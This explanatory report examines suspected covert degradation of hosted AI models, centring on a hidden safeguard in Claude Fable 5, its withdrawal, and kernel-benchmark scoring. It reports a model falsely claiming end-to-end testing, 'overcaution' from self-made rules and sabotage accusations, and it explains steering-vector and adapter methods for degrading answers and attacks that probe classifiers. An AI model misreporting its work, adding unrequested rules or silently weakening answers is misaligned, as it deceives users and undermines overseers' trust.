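# Is a Deployed AI Model Being Made Worse on Purpose? Evidence on Covert Degradation in Specialised Work, and How to Test for It

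## What the suspicion claims, and what else could explain a weak answer

Most people use large AI models over a network, and the company that runs a model can change it at any time. Users of these hosted models often suspect vendors of secretly weakening them after release, and forum users call such models "nerfed". Covert degradation means that a vendor deliberately makes a model's answers worse without telling the user at the time of use. This has happened at least once. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard that weakened answers on frontier AI development, then apologised within days and decided to make the safeguard visible.

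Suppose an engineer asks a leading model for a fast GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. The code compiles and gives correct results, but it runs slower than the routine she hoped to replace. The reply contains no warning or refusal. She asks again and gets a different kernel that isn't much better. She can't tell from the code alone whether the model could have produced a faster one.

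Complaints like hers reached the press in November 2026. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, who says he is a former contract engineer at Anthropic and who wrote that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it runs the model for customers, but that it had limited some skills during training, including kernel work. If that reply is accurate, those deliberate limits could explain the engineer's slow kernel even if nobody tampered with her request.

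Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers. Fable and Mythos belong to a more capable tier than Opus, the older high-end line. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations.

### The path of a request

The engineer's words pass through several pieces of software before the model processes them. Her coding tool is a harness, which is software that supplies a model with instructions, files and tools. The harness places a system prompt (standing instructions she normally never sees) ahead of her request, and adds files and the earlier turns of the session. It also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

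Any of these can make an answer worse without a change to the model, and all of them did in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces two months of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to a lower default effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and a new system-prompt instruction to write briefly. When engineers later removed lines of the system prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Customers who called the same models directly, without the coding tool, would have noticed no change.

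The harness sends the request to an endpoint, the network address for reaching a named model. One model can have several endpoints. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, the interface for programs, and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, so two people who say they use "Claude" may be reaching it by different routes with different faults.

A classifier is a program that sorts requests into categories and can trigger a safeguard. Anthropic describes the classifiers on Fable 5 as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model and the user sees a notice, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release). Handing a flagged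 request to a weaker model and telling the user is a visible fallback. The API blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason in the response. Developers can instead opt in to an automatic fallback, which is recorded in the response data. If a third-party tool ignores that record, its users won't know about the fallback, even though Anthropic disclosed it to the developer.

Fallback is common enough to affect measurements. Anthropic said at launch that it happened in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, most of them science questions. The firm counted the Opus answers in Fable's score, so the published score reflects both models.

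A router then picks the group of servers that will handle the request. In August 2025 Anthropic's router began sending some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The peak was 0.18% on Bedrock, and the share stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. As a result, colleagues could give accurate but conflicting reports of the model's quality in the same week.

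The server holds the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Serving means running a trained model to answer requests, and it includes the hardware, software and settings. One of the settings is numerical precision. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and money but can reduce accuracy, more on some tasks than on others. Small differences in number format can also cause errors when nobody has compressed the model. On one type of chip, Anthropic's code computed the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a 16-bit format, while a compiler moved some of the operations to 32 bits. As a result, parts of the system identified different tokens as the most probable, and the system occasionally dropped the best one.

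In the last step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities, repeating this until the answer is complete. The same request can therefore produce a good kernel once and a poor one five minutes later. On a long task, the harness repeats the whole process many times and feeds earlier output back in, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

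### Six explanations

Users who suspect deliberate degradation usually mean triggered degradation, in which the model gives weaker answers only when a detector places a request in a certain category. The model can write the fast kernel, and would if the request hadn't set off the detector. The hidden safeguard of June 2026 is an example. Weak answers should therefore appear wherever the detector fires, including on requests it misclassifies. Anthropic warned of false positives as it refined its classifiers, so a kernel for weather simulation might set off a detector meant to catch work on rival language models.

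A withheld skill is an ability the vendor chose not to train, or trained away, so the model is weaker at it for every user. The service passes the engineer's request to the model unchanged, but the weights lack the ability, so neither rewording the request nor changing the access route will bring it back. Anthropic's November statement about kernel work describes a withheld skill.

Many users suspect instead that the vendor saves money by selling one model and secretly running a smaller or more heavily quantised one. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* found this theory widespread on forums in spring 2026, usually alongside the claim that Anthropic needed the computing power for Mythos. The company denied it, and had earlier denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. These denials carry some weight because Anthropic backed them with dated,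 technical and rather embarrassing accounts of what had gone wrong, but they are still the vendor's word about its own machines. In April 2026 Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and less than seven weeks later it released Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard. A denial therefore covers only the practice it names, up to the day the company makes it.

Secret cost-cutting is easy to confuse with an accidental fault or a changed setting, because both can weaken answers of all kinds from one day to the next. The lower effort default of March 2026 is a borderline case. It reduced the amount of reasoning per answer, as a cost-cutter would, but Anthropic announced it in the product, gave long delays as the reason and let users switch back. Faults have by far the best track record as an explanation. The complaints of August 2025 and spring 2026 both had real causes,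 which Anthropic says were bugs and misjudged settings.

The model's own conduct could also explain a weak answer. A model can cut corners, follow a rule that nobody gave it, or report work that it did not do. The system card for Mythos 5 describes a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work end to end but had not. In November 2026 Anthropic attributed some of the sabotage reports to "overcaution", its word for a model holding too firmly to rules it made for itself during a long task. To a user, this can look exactly like behaviour the developer ordered. It may also vary with the subject of the work, if training has made the model more cautious about some subjects than others.

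A weak answer could also come from chance or the difficulty of the task. Fast kernels are hard to write, and a model that does well on ordinary code may be poor at them. A user who remembers one brilliant answer and then gets three mediocre ones may be seeing only random variation. Axios adds that people get used to what once amazed them and begin to notice the flaws. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's engineers had full access to the company's systems, yet they at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and their standard evaluations missed the problem. An outsider with a handful of transcripts is in a much worse position, so any such inquiry needs a statistical step later on.

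These explanations lead to different expectations about when the weakness appears and when it goes away.

| Explanation | Does it depend on the topic? | On the date? | On the access route? | On the stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered degradation | Yes, it follows the detector's category | Starts and stops with the safeguard | Only if the safeguard differs between routes | Yes, if the detector picks up the purpose from the request |
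| Withheld skill | Yes, it follows the skill | Changes only with a new model version | No | No |
| Secret cost-cutting | Little, though hard tasks may suffer most | Yes, from the day of the switch; perhaps also with load | Possibly, if the vendor economises on some routes only | No |
| Accidental fault or changed setting | Usually not | Yes, often with a sharp start and end | Often, and strongly | No |
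| The model's own conduct | Possibly | Mostly with a new model version or harness | Yes, where the harness or session length differs | Possibly |
| Chance or task difficulty | Difficulty does, chance does not | No | No | No |

The stated purpose is the most useful column for telling the explanations apart. If the engineer submits the same kernel task twice, once as part of a physics simulation and once as part of training a rival language model, four of the six explanations give no reason for the results to differ. Triggered degradation does, and the model's own conduct might. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against triggered degradation, because a detector could rely on the customer's account or a pattern across many requests, and changing the stated purpose would then have no effect.

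A withheld skill and a hard task also look alike, because either would produce weak kernels on every day, by every route and for every purpose. Comparison with other models can separate them. If the task is simply hard, rival models of similar strength should struggle too, whereas a model with a withheld skill should be unusually weak at kernels but strong elsewhere. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so any difference between them must come from what surrounds the weights. Comparing the two is a useful test only if the suspected safeguard is off on Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the more permissive safeguards on Mythos mainly concern biology and cybersecurity, so equal results on kernels would prove little.

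More than one explanation can be true at once. Anthropic's replies in November 2026 combine a withheld skill with overcaution and ordinary mistakes, and a user who encounters all three in one afternoon will find a single cause more believable than a combination.

### Intended, disclosed, visible

Public arguments about degraded models tend not to separate whether the vendor meant to weaken the answers, whether it disclosed this in some document, and whether the user could see it while using the model. In nearly every known case, the answer is yes to some of these questions and no to others.

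Anthropic intended the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 and disclosed it in a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places it on page 13. The safeguard was designed to be invisible in use, as Anthropic stated in the same document. A customer who had read page 13 knew that some answers would be worse but could not tell whether hers was one of them. This is covert degradation despite the disclosure, because the definition depends on what the user learns at the time of use. The visible fallback that replaced the safeguard is just as intentional and may reduce quality as much for a flagged user, but she knows to take the task elsewhere.

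Bugs are at the other end of the range. Anthropic did not intend the 2025 routing error and did not disclose it until after finding it, and users could see only its effects. The instruction to write briefly is harder to classify, because Anthropic added it on purpose but did not foresee that it would harm coding. "Deliberate" has to describe the weakening, not just the change that caused it, or every software update that accidentally made a model worse would count as sabotage.

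Reasonable people will disagree about the limit on kernel skills. Anthropic intended it, and users see no notice when they run into it. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's position that it had disclosed the limit. A withheld skill still differs from triggered degradation, because the model gives every customer the best kernel it can write. An engineer who has lost a week to slow code may see little difference, but the distinction greatly affects what she can hope to prove. An outsider can look for the difference a detector makes between one request and another, but a skill missing from the weights leaves no such difference, so she depends largely on what the vendor has chosen to publish.

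## Read what the vendor has declared: the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and its removal

The engineer with the slow kernel can start by reading what the vendor has published about the model, before running any tests. She should look for kinds of request that get special treatment, and for any sign of whether users are told when it happens. Reading was enough to discover that Claude Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard, and as far as the public record shows, no one outside Anthropic discovered it any other way.

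### What the safeguard was aimed at

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording of the system card. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models (LLMs), such as Claude. Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which prepare enormous amounts of text and feed it to a new model in the first and longest stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, the software that spreads a training run over many chips and keeps it going when some of them fail; and accelerator design, the design of the chips themselves, most familiarly GPUs.

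Work on a GPU kernel doesn't clearly fit these examples. An engineer who speeds up a kernel for an existing chip isn't designing a chip, but large training runs depend on fast kernels, so a detector could have either flagged her request or let it through. Anthropic published no definition that would settle whether such work was covered.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Assuming all the affected requests came from those organisations, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, in proportion to their number, or 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%. Anthropic didn't publish their share of traffic, but in either case a laboratory that trains language models faced a risk at least a hundred times the average customer's.

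Fable 5's other safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). All of these used a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, which was then the latest Opus model. For frontier LLM work, however, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". The user would keep getting answers from Fable 5, but they would be weaker, and the user would not be notified.

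The launch post, which most customers would have read, gave no hint of the hidden safeguard. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the post, in which Anthropic listed the visible categories and added that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Requests weakened by the hidden safeguard also involved no fallback, so a customer who relied on the post would have counted the weakened answers as full-strength ones. Anthropic's statement was nearly true when averaged over all users, but it was wrong for the customers who had the most reason to ask about degradation.

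### Three ways to weaken an answer

In the original card, Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. It did not say which one or ones it used. Engineers normally use these standard techniques to make models better or more obedient, and each acts at a different stage in handling a request.

With prompt modification, once the detector flags a request, software edits it before it reaches the model. The software might add an instruction to keep to textbook methods, or cut some of the material the user supplied, such as measurements showing where a kernel loses time. The model then answers the edited request as well as it can. If told to prefer short and readable code, for example, it might write a kernel that repeatedly fetches the same numbers from slow memory instead of keeping them close to the processor. The code would compile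 and give correct results, but run slowly. Anthropic's own instruction to write briefly, in spring 2026, showed that a line of text can harm coding even when nobody intends it to. The method takes little work and is easy to switch on for a single request, but the model has any added words in its input and may reveal the change by mentioning them.

Steering vectors leave the text alone and change the model's intermediate calculations. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Certain directions in the space of these numbers correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its language or its tone. To build a steering vector, engineers can run the model on two sets of examples that differ mainly in one respect, say expert code and careless code. They record the activations *h* at a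 chosen layer and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = average *h* (careless code) − average *h* (expert code)

When a flagged request comes in, the serving software adds a multiple of this vector at that layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The later layers work from the shifted numbers, so the answer moves towards careless code. The factor α sets the strength of the shift. If α is too small, it has little effect, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense, which would reveal the interference. It is also difficult to target only code quality, because a direction that separates good code from bad in the examples may also capture other differences between them. But the user's prompt stays unchanged, and there is no added instruction for the model to repeat.

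Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, changes the weights, or more exactly adds to them. Ordinary fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and adjusts all of its weights. PEFT freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. In its most common form, low-rank adaptation, engineers take a large table of weights *W* and add the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

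*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A vendor could train these extra weights on mediocre solutions to the targeted tasks until the model reliably produced similar ones. Because the addition is so small, a server can keep it in memory beside the main model and apply it to only some requests. This method probably gives the vendor more control than the other two over how the model fails, since the training examples can consist of code that looks competent but performs badly.

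Unlike a model from which a skill was withheld, a model with an adapter of this kind still has the ability in its original weights, and the ability returns as soon as the software stops adding *BA*. Because the degradation is triggered in this way, an outsider has some chance of detecting it by comparing requests.

Some press coverage got the mechanism wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that someone using Fable 5 to build an AI would be moved to a less capable model, which the original card rules out. A user who checked whether a smaller model had secretly answered her would therefore have been looking for the wrong thing.

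### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours researchers, developers and policy experts were objecting on social media to the paragraph in the card. On Wednesday 10 June the company told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026) dates the apology to Thursday, perhaps because the newspaper is published in Pakistan, where it was already the next day.

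ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers on X, posted a fuller statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. From that week, flagged requests would get the same visible fallback as those in biology and cybersecurity, but the restriction would stay. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

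On Thursday 11 June Anthropic revised the system card. The cover is still dated 9 June, but Anthropic added a changelog stating that a previous version had described "the initial version" of these safeguards. It rewrote Section 1.5 to describe the visible fallback and deleted a footnote about the alignment properties of models running the earlier safeguard (whether they still behave as intended). It kept a section on model welfare, with a note that the concerns there relate to the earlier version.

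The new Section 1.5 names the same three kinds of work as the old one but omits the list of methods and the 0.03% estimate. Readers can still learn from the card's changelog that a different safeguard once existed, but to learn how it worked they need the passages that bloggers quoted in June. Saving a dated copy of a model's card on the day of release would help anyone who expects to argue about the model's behaviour later.

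The newsletter Confluence (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on the evening of Friday 12 June that it was suspending access to the model. Fable 5 later came back, and by August Anthropic was loosening its biology safeguards. But outsiders had less than four days with the model in June, and the hidden safeguard was in place for only part of that time.

### Whether it ran, and whether anyone measured it

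Reports disagree on whether the hidden safeguard ever operated. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* says that Anthropic "had planned" to degrade the model's performance invisibly, which suggests that the company dropped the plan before it took effect. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) describes the policy as having already "discreetly hamstrung" researchers.

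The primary documents favour Dent. In the original card Anthropic wrote "we've implemented new interventions". The future tense that follows ("will not be visible", "will limit effectiveness") describes what users of the new model could expect, and may be where the idea of a mere plan came from. The changelog records an update to the safeguards' behaviour as well as their description, and there would have been no behaviour to update if they had never run. ClaudeDevs also used the past tense, writing "We went with invisible safeguards".

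Anthropic's Edwin Arbus removed most of the remaining doubt in November, when he answered the new accusations on X. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to Arbus, the company applied safeguards that users could not see to some LLM research in the first two days after Fable 5 launched. He called this "a mistake", according to *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (MadRobot, 2026). Cornelißen points out that this was an employee's post, not a formal company notice, though Arbus wrote as "we". The post is still good evidence that the mechanism was live for about two days, because Arbus had nothing to gain by confessing to something that hadn't happened, and two days from 9 June fits the date of the revised card.

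Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the safeguard's effect. Some accounts mention the research firm SemiAnalysis in a way that could suggest it investigated, but The News International names the firm only among those who called the policy "secret sabotage". That is a judgement on what Anthropic had written, not a test result. The objections that Goldman collected also respond to the paragraph in the card, and none of them reports an observed case of a degraded answer.

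Testers were unlikely to catch the hidden safeguard at work. They had two days, didn't know exactly which requests set off the detector, and had no unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. The trigger was so rare that random testing would almost never have hit it. Independent organisations also reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that refusals and fallbacks from the visible safeguards kept them from fully evaluating the model.

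So there is firm evidence that the safeguard existed and ran, but no outside evidence of how well it worked. It could have ruined the answers it touched or barely changed them. The 0.03% figure is Anthropic's advance estimate of how often the safeguard would act, and the passage containing it doesn't estimate how much quality a flagged user would lose. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to try covert degradation, but it doesn't prove that a vendor can cripple a model unnoticed.

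### The argument over hiding it

In the ClaudeDevs statement, Anthropic defended the secrecy on the grounds that users can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who wants help with a forbidden task can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. Each attempt shows clearly whether the safeguard was triggered, and an automated attack needs the same signal. The UK's AI Security Institute has published an attack on Anthropic's classifiers that improves its prompts based on whether they are flagged.

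To withstand this, a visible classifier has to catch near variants of a forbidden request as well, so it also flags innocent users. A hidden safeguard gives the attacker no such signal, so the vendor can draw the boundary more tightly. Anthropic said that this let it "ship quickly with very few false positives". The argument is coherent, and it explains why the company warned of more false positives in the same statement as its apology.

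Hiding the safeguard has a drawback that Anthropic did not consider in its statement. When users see a notice on an innocent request, they can complain and the vendor can fix the classifier, but they can't report a mistake they don't know about. Users therefore could not check the claim of very few false positives, and Anthropic lost its best source of reports on the detector's errors. If it had slowly widened the category of affected requests, outsiders would have seen at most a vague decline.

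Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI, raised the same difficulty for testers, who could no longer tell whether the model had failed a task or been blocked from doing it. Using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to measure ability assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. Suppose Fable 5 had solved 40 of 100 tasks about training infrastructure. Under a visible safeguard, the tester could see that, say, 30 had gone to Opus, and report Fable's score on the other 70. Under the hidden one, she would have only the total, and couldn't tell which of the 60 failures were tasks the model couldn't do and which were tasks Anthropic had stopped it from doing. Any weak result near the targeted subjects became ambiguous, even on tasks that hadn't set off the detector. Governments and customers rely on such tests to judge what a model can do, and an understated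 score can mislead them as much as an inflated one.

Secrecy might not stop a large laboratory, which could put the same problem to several models, notice that Fable did unusually badly on some subjects, and treat those answers as refusals. A student with a small budget couldn't afford to do this. But a laboratory that has never seen Fable's best work on a problem has no baseline for judging a weak answer, and even the best rival models may do worse. Whether a laboratory could detect the degradation therefore depends on how large it was, which nobody outside the vendor knows.

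Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked in Interconnects why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests, as it did elsewhere. If hiding a safeguard makes it narrower and harder to evade, the case for hiding one is strongest in biology and cybersecurity, where the dangers are more immediate. Yet Anthropic told users every time in those fields. The wish to launch quickly explains part of this. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers ahead of their precision to launch Fable sooner. It had apparently run short of time for the fourth category and chosen the quickest method.

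Later events weaken the case for secrecy further. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, an Anthropic help page, lists frontier LLM development among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The ranking is Anthropic's own and gives no rates, so it could mean only that the other categories are worse. Still, three months after Anthropic had described a trade-off between visibility and precision, the visible classifier for frontier LLM development was one of its more precise ones.

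The same help page describes a different response to probing. When a classifier in one of those three categories blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the request anyway, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". An attacker who needs thousands of attempts therefore has to pay for all of them. Innocent users occasionally have to pay for a refusal too, but they at least know that their request was refused.

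### The argument over the limits themselves

People objected both to the secrecy and to Anthropic's decision to restrict AI research at all. The visible fallback left the restriction in place.

The company's main reason was that Claude might help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own more quickly, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had raised this worry in a risk report in February 2026, and admitted in the card that it was unsure how severe the risk was. It also noted that recent models could speed up their own development. Finally, its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to ignore the terms. After the backlash, a spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a further reason, national security, which section 1.5 of the card does not mention. The spokesperson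 said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that runs them well, and that Claude should not help adversaries optimise theirs.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy would damage the cause of AI safety. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that it lent credibility to the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His objection about credibility holds even if Anthropic was sincere, because a rule that restrains competitors and spares its author looks the same whatever the motive. Anthropic made this worse by calling the mechanism "competitive use safeguards" in the model welfare section of its card.

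Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that the frontier would still advance because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research. Weakening the model for everyone else who attempted such research would also widen the gap between the leader and the rest. If the aim was to slow AI's improvement of itself, he proposed that the laboratory with the top model agree not to use it for frontier work while everyone else had access, since the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

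Howard's proposal works only until a follower, helped by the leader's model, overtakes the leader. The restriction would then have to pass to the new leader, who may never have agreed to it. The proposal also doesn't address Anthropic's stated worry, which was about careless developers getting hold of powerful systems. Readers who mainly fear the speed of the leading laboratory will find Howard persuasive, but those who mainly fear less careful laboratories close behind will find Anthropic's limit more sensible if they accept that Anthropic is one of the careful ones, which many of its critics did not.

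Lambert's position was narrower than his angriest quotations suggest. In Interconnects he granted that Anthropic was within its power to run the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and was "intellectually consistent" in doing so, though he found them frustrating. He applied the phrase "categorically misaligned AI" to a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user. He worried that a model might next silently manipulate a workplace because it judges the work unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not taken that step. He also said that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own profession. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected more broadly that concentrating such capabilities slows science and technology for everyone.

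Fewer people defended the limits, and those who did seldom defended the secrecy. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) argues that restricting help with AI development fits what Anthropic has long said in public about the pace of the technology. Some critics see only a wish to hold back competitors, and he replies that both motives can be true. He still calls the hidden safeguard "a terrible decision". Goldman found two prominent people who were enthusiastic about the release, but neither defended the hidden limit. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School praised the model's performance without dwelling on its restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", which reads more as a mild complaint from an employee than as a defence.

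### How much the episode supports later suspicions

After June 2026, nobody can rule out covert degradation on the grounds that a serious vendor would never do it. A user who suspects it can reasonably start from a higher probability than before. How much higher depends on the work she does, and the June figures give a rough idea of how much that matters.

Suppose that one ordinary answer in ten was bad, and that every answer the safeguard affected was bad too. For an average customer in those two days, with 0.03% of requests affected, the chance that a given bad answer came from the safeguard was about 0.3%. At an organisation with 30% of requests affected, it was about 81%. The 10% is invented and the 30% comes from the rough calculation above, but no reasonable choice of numbers would make the two chances similar. A team building a pretraining pipeline therefore had good reason to worry,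 while a novelist who found Fable dull on 9 June had little reason to blame the safeguard.

The June figures don't carry over to later models, for which the share of affected requests is unknown and may be zero. But the episode suggests where to look, because Anthropic targeted a few kinds of work for which it had published a motive. This lends some support to a suspicion about accelerator software and almost none to a complaint that Claude has become worse at everything.

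Anthropic itself disclosed the mechanism on the day of release, in a document it could expect researchers to read. A vendor with that habit would probably disclose the next one, and a vendor that wanted to keep such a mechanism completely secret would have to rely on the silence of everyone who had built it. But outsiders found nothing that Anthropic hadn't told them. If the company had left out one paragraph, the safeguard might have run for months, and the lack of any reported detection would have looked reassuring. The backlash may also have taught other companies that disclosing a hidden safeguard is what gets a vendor into trouble.

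By November the company's position had changed. Breunig quotes the launch post for Fable 5.2, in which Anthropic said it had limited some AI research skills during training without affecting related ones such as agentic coding (long programming tasks that the model carries out by itself), hardware development and traditional machine-learning research. The post added, "We do not alter these capabilities as the model is being served to users". Read strictly, "these capabilities" refers only to the related ones, so the statement doesn't cover the skills that Anthropic had limited. The spokesperson's later denial covers most of what was left out, because it applied to answers about AI research in general.

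Anyone who now suspects triggered degradation in Fable 5.2 is therefore making a more serious accusation than the critics made in June. The critics objected to a practice that Anthropic had described in print, whereas this accusation implies that the company is doing something it has expressly said it does not do. Evidence from Fable 5 can't be used to support that claim.

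## Kernel code: a skill limited in training, and what the benchmarks show

Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5.2 in at least one area, and this affects the engineer's kind of work. Pearl reports that on 25 November 2026 Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied to Pietro Schirano's complaint on X, saying the company had "limited some AI research skills in training, like kernel work". Arbus wrote that this left the model "roughly as capable as Opus 5.5", presumably at those skills, since Anthropic sells Fable as the stronger model.

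This statement, unlike a denial, gives a level at which the model should perform. Outsiders can measure kernels more easily than most code, because a kernel's output is either correct or not and anyone with the right chip can time it.

### What a fast kernel takes

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units and a large main memory that is slow by comparison. In many operations, moving data to and from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the skill in writing kernels is in moving less data.

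Suppose a program must multiply every number in an array by one constant, add another constant, and replace any negative result with zero. The array holds a billion two-byte numbers, so it takes up 2 gigabytes. A programmer who writes one kernel per step makes the chip read and write the whole array three times, which moves 12 gigabytes. If she fuses the steps into one kernel, the chip reads each number once, does all three operations and writes the result, which moves 4 gigabytes. On a GPU that moves 3 terabytes a second, the first version takes about 4 milliseconds and the second about 1.3, and the results are the same.

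Multiplying large tables of numbers, which is much of the work in training a language model, is harder. The calculation uses each number many times, so a good kernel copies small blocks into the fast memory beside the arithmetic units and reuses them as much as it can before fetching more. The blocks must be small enough to fit in that memory but large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. The best size depends on the shape of the tables and the model of the chip, so experts still time many variants.

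Training repeats a few such operations an enormous number of times. If one kernel takes a fraction *f* of a run's time and somebody makes it *s* times faster, the new running time, as a share of the old, is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

If a training run costs $100 million in computing time and spends 30% of that time in one kernel, doubling the kernel's speed shortens the run by 15% and saves $15 million. Even a 10% speedup saves about $2.7 million. A model that writes excellent kernels therefore makes its successors cheaper to train, which is probably why Anthropic counts kernel writing as an AI research skill. But weather forecasters and physicists need fast kernels too, and limiting the skill in training affects them as much as it affects a rival laboratory.

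### Correct first, then fast

KernelBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers introduced in 2025, gives a model 250 pieces of code written with PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. They range from single operations to complete networks. For each one, the model has to write a replacement that computes the same thing faster. The test software runs both versions on random inputs and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than a small tolerance, the replacement fails. Otherwise, the software calculates the speedup by dividing the original's running time by the replacement's.

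The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the original:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above *p*) / (number of tasks)

Here is how it works for a model that attempts five tasks.

| Task | Correct? | Speedup | Counts for fast_0 | Counts for fast_1 | Counts for fast_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
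| B | Yes | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | 5.0 | No | No | No |
| E | Doesn't compile | – | No | No | No |
| **Score** | | | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Like the kernel for task C, the engineer's kernel works but runs slower than the code it was meant to replace. If training had removed a model's knowledge of how to make kernels fast but left its general programming intact, fast_1 and fast_2 would fall while fast_0 would hardly change. A tester who checked only whether the code worked would therefore miss the loss.

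The same model can get very different scores, partly because scores depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a kernel takes 8 milliseconds, while PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds when it runs the original code step by step and 7 when its compiler first fuses some of the steps. The kernel's speedup is 1.25 against the first baseline and 0.875 against the second, so it counts towards fast_1 only against the first. Changing the hardware can also reverse a ranking, because a block size that suits one chip may not suit another, and a new compiler version can speed up either the kernel or the baseline.

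The number of attempts has a still larger effect. If a model has a 20% chance of writing a fast, correct kernel on each independent try, a tester who keeps the best of ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting one. A laboratory that publishes best-of-ten results could therefore accurately report 89% for a model that succeeds only 20% of the time for users who ask once. Letting the model time its own attempts on a GPU will usually raise the score further.

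More reasoning effort can lower a model's score. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that on FrontierCode, a general coding benchmark, the model scored 49.1% at the second-highest effort setting and 45.7% at the highest, which cost about three times as much per task ($44.70 against $14.19). A user who chooses the highest setting for a difficult kernel may not get the model's best work.

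### Where Anthropic disclosed the limit

The launch post of 9 November had already mentioned the limit that Arbus described. The post listed agentic coding and hardware development as unaffected, but kernel work overlaps with both, so customers need an example like the one Arbus gave to know where the boundary lies. The boundary may also have moved since June, when the hidden safeguard covered AI chip design, according to the card's text as Willison quotes it.

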